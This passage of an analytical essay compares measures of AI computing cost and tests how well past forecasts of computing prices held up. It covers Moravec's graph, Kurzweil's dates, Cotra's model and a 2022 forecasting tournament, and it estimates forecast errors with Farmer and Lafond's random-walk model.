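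The price per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. The quality adjustment depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its original size.

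| Measure | Source | Annual gain per dollar | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Four-year rate | 1.8-fold | 4 |
| Tokens from the same model | Zhu | 1.1-fold | 23 |
| Tokens of the same quality | Zhu | 2.1-fold | 3.2 |
| Fixed GPQA Diamond score, open models | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.2-fold | 1.6 |
| Fixed benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.0–1.4 |
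| Fixed performance on five benchmarks | Roodman | 13-fold | 0.9 |

Tenfold every four years is therefore far too slow a rate for a fixed level of benchmark performance. Even the low end of the interval for GPQA Diamond, combined with the hardware gain, gives a twofold improvement a year. But the same rate is too fast for the posted price of tokens from an existing model, because sellers set that price and don't have to lower it when their costs fall.

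### What a forecaster must hold fixed

A forecaster first has to choose whether to hold the model or its performance fixed. For customers who always buy the best model, both change. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. The number of agents that a given set of chips can run also depends heavily on the model. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

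The length of the prompt matters almost as much. In its May calculation, Epoch AI found that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. If agents work with longer and longer documents, tokens per dollar could fall even while the hardware improves. Agents also resend much of the same text at each step, and a system that has stored its earlier results can skip most of the work of processing it. SemiAnalysis therefore added recorded traffic from coding agents to its benchmark, which had used single requests of fixed length. Because the benchmark changed, a jump between the old and new results would not show progress in hardware.

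The projection also needs to hold the speed for each user constant. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 per second and could wait about nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and the first token nearly always arrived within 0.2 seconds. If the system costs the same to run in both cases, each token costs 61 times as much at the faster speed. The best chip can also depend on the required speed. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from British universities, finds that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

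The last choice is which price to use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* divides tokens per second by the hourly rent of the chips, using market prices where they are available. That suits a customer choosing what to rent today. But rents can change while the hardware and software stay the same, so a forecast of technical progress should use the owner's cost and hold the model, prompt length and speed constant.

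## Judging a projection by the record of earlier ones

After choosing a measure, a price and a growth rate, forecasters still have to decide how far to trust the projection. One way is to run a hindcast, which means applying a forecasting method to past data and comparing the result with what followed. Economists and physicists have done this for the costs of dozens of technologies. Several well-known forecasts of computing prices have also reached their target dates, so they can be checked against actual prices.

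### Hindcasts across many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting a product's unit cost, using records of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, that each covered 10 to 39 years. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For each technology and each year, Nagy and colleagues fitted the rules to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

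Wright's law, which predicts costs from production, gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law, which predicts them from time, was close behind. The two laws predicted almost the same costs because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. Forecasts differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so how erratic a measure has been matters more than the choice of rule.

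Nordhaus proposed a rule that combines Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. They blamed overfitting, in which a flexible formula matches random variation in past data. The super-exponential curves for computing could also overfit, because they add a parameter to the ordinary exponential.

### How the error grows with time

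Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a Moore's-law forecast should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average change per year and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A shock shifts all later costs, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind its old trend line. If a forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

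*K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which adds to the forecast's error every year. For a ten-year forecast from a ten-year record, the two terms are equal.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. They estimated each rate of improvement from only five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Unusually fast or slow improvement in one year tended to continue into the next. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the following year, the formula closely matched the errors.

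Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. They used the full records to exclude 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Even the 53 that remained tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast when the forecast looked more than 11 years ahead.

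### A ten-year forecast of operations per dollar

Applying the formula to the four-year rate requires a value for *K*, which AI Impacts did not estimate. The value for transistor costs is a reasonable substitute. In Farmer and Lafond's data, those costs fell tenfold every 4.6 years, with a *K* of 0.24. *K* was higher for hard disks (0.32) and DRAM (0.38).

At tenfold every four years, computing per dollar grows 316-fold in ten years. The table shows the 90% range around that gain for records of different lengths. The ranges are calculated using the transistor value, assuming it is known exactly.

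| Length of record | Independent yearly shocks | Shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36- to 2,700-fold | 19- to 5,300-fold |
| 10 years | 54- to 1,800-fold | 30- to 3,300-fold |
| 25 years | 72- to 1,400-fold | 44- to 2,300-fold |
| Unlimited | 91- to 1,100-fold | 59- to 1,700-fold |

The last column is more realistic because it uses the correction that matched the hindcasts. With a 25-year record, like the one used to estimate the tenfold-every-four-years rate, the actual gain could easily be seven times larger or smaller than the forecast. Even with an unlimited record, it could still be about five times larger or smaller.

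Since the early 2010s, chip performance per dollar has grown at a rate of about 16-fold per decade. If the four-year rate had still applied, the probability of a gain that small would have been about 0.7% with the transistor value of *K*, or 6% with the DRAM value, so chance is a poor explanation. The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant, but AI Impacts' later data suggest that any slowdown happened before 2011, four years before it published the four-year figure.

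A forecaster in 2015 could have used only the latest five years of data, when progress was closer to tenfold every twelve years. That gives a central forecast of 7-fold and a 90% range from 0.4-fold to 113-fold. The range includes the actual gain, but it's so wide that it also includes the possibility of computing becoming more expensive. On average, Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors from longer records, up to the 16 years they could test well. Using only recent data improves a forecast if the rate of progress has changed, but makes it less accurate if the rate hasn't.

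### Production data and expert opinion

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used data on 51 technologies to test whether knowing future production would improve forecasts. The forecasts from Wright's law used the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, but were only slightly more accurate than those from a simple time trend.

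Their figures for computer hardware show that production data would have helped little. Taking production into account lowers the unexplained yearly variation in transistor costs from 0.240 to 0.226 and in DRAM costs from 0.383 to 0.380. For hard disks it raises the variation from 0.314 to 0.364. Cumulative production of these goods grew so smoothly that it added little information beyond the date. The two rules would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up, as it has for AI chips, but the historical test includes few such cases.

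*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts made from earlier years, by both human experts and models, against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), these were onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules, nuclear electricity and two kinds of electrolysis cell. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges.

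Both approaches underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were higher than the actual cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues suspected that energy policies and market forces had changed the whole sector, so the misses probably share a cause and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

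The four-year rate for computing was wrong in the other direction, so a forecaster can't correct a projection by assuming that extrapolation is always too optimistic or always too cautious.

### Moravec's graph

Moravec's 1997 graph of computing power per dollar is the best-known success among individual forecasts. As Grace read and converted it, the graph implied a price of $1 per gigaflop in 2015, and she had found a price of about $3. This threefold error is small after 18 years, since at tenfold growth every four years it amounts to a delay of less than two years.

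The size of the error depends on which hardware is included. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* gives the $3 price for combinations of CPUs and GPUs. It also gives other prices, and Wikipedia's table of computing costs gives a lower one.

| Hardware in 2015 | Price per gigaflop | Error of the $1 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's cheapest entry | Under $0.30 | More than 3-fold too expensive |
| Cheapest CPU and GPU combinations | $3 | 3-fold too cheap |
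| CPUs alone | At least $11 | At least 11-fold too cheap |
| Rented computing | About $160 | 160-fold too cheap |

AI Impacts later found records that implied 2015 prices well below $3, and could not explain the difference. The forecast may therefore have been too pessimistic about GPUs. The outcomes are so far apart that a forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten and still match one of them.

Moravec's unit is a reason to compare his projection with CPUs rather than GPUs, since his graph counts the instructions of general-purpose machines. He did not count specialised hardware at its full speed. For example, he rated the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess, but at only 1,000 MIPS for general work. A GPU is less specialised than a chess chip, but it too reaches its rated speed only on suitable work.

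A later remark by Moravec, which Grace quotes, allows a rough check in MIPS. In 1998 he put the power available to a typical robotics program at 500 MIPS, and in 2009 he put a home computer at about 10,000. Steady growth from 500 MIPS to the graph's 2.3 million in 2015 would have reached about 117,000 in 2009. His 2009 figure was about 12 times lower, close to the 11-fold error for CPUs in 2015. The machines may have had different prices, but general-purpose computing fell behind the graph in both checks.

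The text accompanying the graph gave a faster growth rate, with computer performance doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. Seventeen such doublings from 500 MIPS would have given 66 million MIPS in 2015, almost 30 times the value Grace read from the graph. The forecast therefore counts as successful only if we judge it by the graph's projection rather than by the latest growth rate in the text.

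Moravec also changed his target over the years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain, at 10 trillion operations per second, by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to match it, at 100 trillion operations per second, by about 2030. The new target required 100 times as much computing per dollar, so comparing only the dates would miss how much the forecast had changed. His reasons for the changes included a new estimate of the brain's needs and the rapid price falls of the 1990s.

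GPU arithmetic met the earlier target before its later date. The $270 graphics card in the 2023 forum post on super-exponential growth does 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Four of them cost a little over $1,000 and come close to the later target. If GPU arithmetic counts, Moravec's forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s were good or even cautious.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil measures progress in calculations per second per $1,000, a looser unit than FLOPS because it doesn't specify the kind of calculation. The sources for his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* include several online chronologies of computer history and an article in *BYTE* magazine.

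In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would do about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. That was too high for CPUs, since a good one at the time did roughly a tenth as many. Graphics cards reached that speed a year early, in 2008, when AMD released the $299 Radeon HD 4870, with a peak of 1.2 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

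A later forecast was too high on any hardware. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. At the $270 card's price per operation, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second that year, so the forecast was 250 times too high. It was still 56 times too high compared with 4-bit operations on NVIDIA's GB300, which came out two years later. Kurzweil later lowered his estimate for the brain from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶, which would only halve these errors.

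The essay's forecast assumed that growth would keep speeding up, which helps explain why it missed by so much more than the one for 2009. *Moores law over 125 years* (2023), a newer version of the chart, still puts the doubling time at one year for the past 35 years, or tenfold every 3.3 years, faster than nearly all the measured rates since 2010. The chart plots the leading machine of each period, so whoever compiles it can switch to a new kind of hardware whenever the old kind slows down. This describes the frontier fairly, but a buyer who has to stay with one kind of machine won't see the same growth.

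### Cotra's model and the 2022 tournament

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model of when AI developers could afford the computing to train a transformative AI system. One of its inputs was the number of operations that a dollar buys. This is a total amount of work, so it depends on how long a chip runs and how much of its speed developers can use. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a forecasting tournament.

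Cotra's starting level needed a large correction within two years. In 2020, Cotra used the rental price of NVIDIA's V100 chip and assumed that developers used a third of its speed. In 2022, Cotra pointed out that the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful, that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and that developers were by then using about half of a chip's speed. Together these changes raise operations per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14.

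The revised forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Undoing the corrections suggests that the original model implied about 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷. One way to score both is to take an H100 on a one-year contract in October 2025, at about $1.70 an hour, and assume that the developer uses half of its 16-bit speed:

990 trillion × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds / $1.70 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

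By this measure, the original forecast was about two to four times too low and the revised one almost four times too high. Cotra overcorrected, at least for a customer who rents at market prices.

Cotra's assumed growth rate was more accurate than the starting level. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, or fall tenfold every 8.3 years. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for the period since the early 2010s. Cotra considered the older, faster trend but gave more weight to recent data. The assumption runs to 2100, though, so it remains untested for almost all of the period it covers.

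The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, forecast the lowest retail price of a gigaflop on a widely used processor by the end of 2024. Their median forecast, converted to Cotra's unit, was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

The forecasters were far too pessimistic. If the $270 graphics card runs at full speed for three years, it does about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of its price, 11 times the forecast. If it averaged a third of that speed because it was idle part of the time, the figure would still be nearly four times the forecast. Hadshar found that the forecast was already wrong in 2023, and that Epoch AI's estimate of the current level lay outside the forecasters' 90% range.

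Much of the error came from the starting level. Some forecasters used old price data, so they predicted future prices higher than those already on offer. Teams discussed whether prices might return to falling tenfold every four or eight years, but a forecast that starts from a price several years out of date will be wrong even if it gets the rate of decline right.

| Forecast | Unit | Forecast value | Outcome used here | Error |
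|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1997 graph, for 2015 | Price per gigaflop | $1 | $3 | 3-fold too cheap |
| Kurzweil, 2001, for about 2023 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹³ | 250-fold too high |
| Cotra's 2020 model, for 2025 | Operations per dollar | 3–6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2- to 4-fold too low |
| Cotra's 2022 revision, for 2025 | Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4-fold too high |
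| Tournament, 2022, for 2024 | Operations per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 11-fold too low |

### Sound method or a convenient machine

Several of these scores would change with a different but defensible choice of hardware. If the graphics card runs at half speed for three years, and only its purchase price counts, it does 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, which is exactly Cotra's revised forecast. This match is weak evidence for the forecast because nobody would train a large model on such cards, but someone looking for a successful forecast could choose it. In Hadshar's comparison, the revised forecast is too low because Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 is already higher.

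The tournament's question was better in this respect because it specified the kind of price, the currency year and the type of processor in advance, which made the miss hard to explain away. Moravec and Kurzweil left more of these choices open. Moravec's forecasts still deserve some credit, because GPU arithmetic came close to them decades later and a random guess could have been wrong by many powers of ten. They are weaker evidence for his growth rate, since general-purpose computing fell behind and a new kind of chip made up the difference.

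Kurzweil's 2023 forecast is the clearest failure, because it is wrong under any reasonable choice of chip or number format. The statistical hindcasts also fit the pattern, since the simplest methods did about as well as any and forecasts that added acceleration did worse.

### The few tests of transfer

Nearly all of this record concerns forecasts of a measure from its own past values. Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of transistors from earlier transistor costs, and the cost of beer from earlier beer costs. They noted that no single number can describe a technology's performance, since a computer has speed and storage capacity as well as a price, but they tracked one unit cost for each product. None of the hindcasts used the growth rate of one measure to predict another.

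In his 1997 paper, Moravec claimed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing, at about one byte for each calculation per second. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had about a trillion of each. He thought customers kept the ratio steady by considering whether their next dollar was better spent on speed or on memory.

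The ratio then fell steeply. LineShine has about 13,000 trillion bytes of memory and a Linpack speed of 2.2 million trillion operations per second, or about 0.006 bytes for each operation per second. That is roughly 1/170 of Moravec's ratio, a fall of about 17% a year since 1998. A forecaster who had correctly predicted LineShine's speed, but relied on a ratio that had held for half a century to estimate its memory, would have overestimated the memory 170-fold.

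The TEPS projection is the other transfer with a known outcome. Its price was far too low, but its conversion ratio held steady in the best comparison, partly because software improved. One large failure and one lucky success are too few to show how much such ratios usually change over time.

Farmer and Lafond's estimates provide a rough substitute for a test. If a forecaster had applied the growth rate for transistors to other hardware for ten years, the forecast gain per dollar would have been too high by a factor of 1.6 for DRAM and 4 for laser diodes, but too low by a factor of 2.2 for hard disks. These errors are modest because all four products improved quickly. Applying the same rate to solar modules would have overestimated the gain by a factor of 55.

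The yearly rates for the four kinds of hardware have a standard deviation of about 0.09 in natural logarithms. If the conversion ratio for a new measure drifts by an unknown yearly amount of that size, the drift adds (10 × 0.09)², or about 0.8, to the squared error of a ten-year forecast. For the transistor example with a 25-year record, the squared error rises from about 1.5 to 2.3. The 90% range widens from a factor of 7 in each direction to a factor of 12, so the range around a forecast of 316-fold growth would run from about 26-fold to 3,800-fold.

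Some of the spread between the four rates is noise, which makes this estimate too wide. But all four products improve quickly, and a measure such as memory latency could differ from arithmetic by much more. The calculation also assumes that the ratio is as likely to rise as to fall. Where designers have been adding arithmetic faster than memory or network capacity, the central forecast should also be lower.
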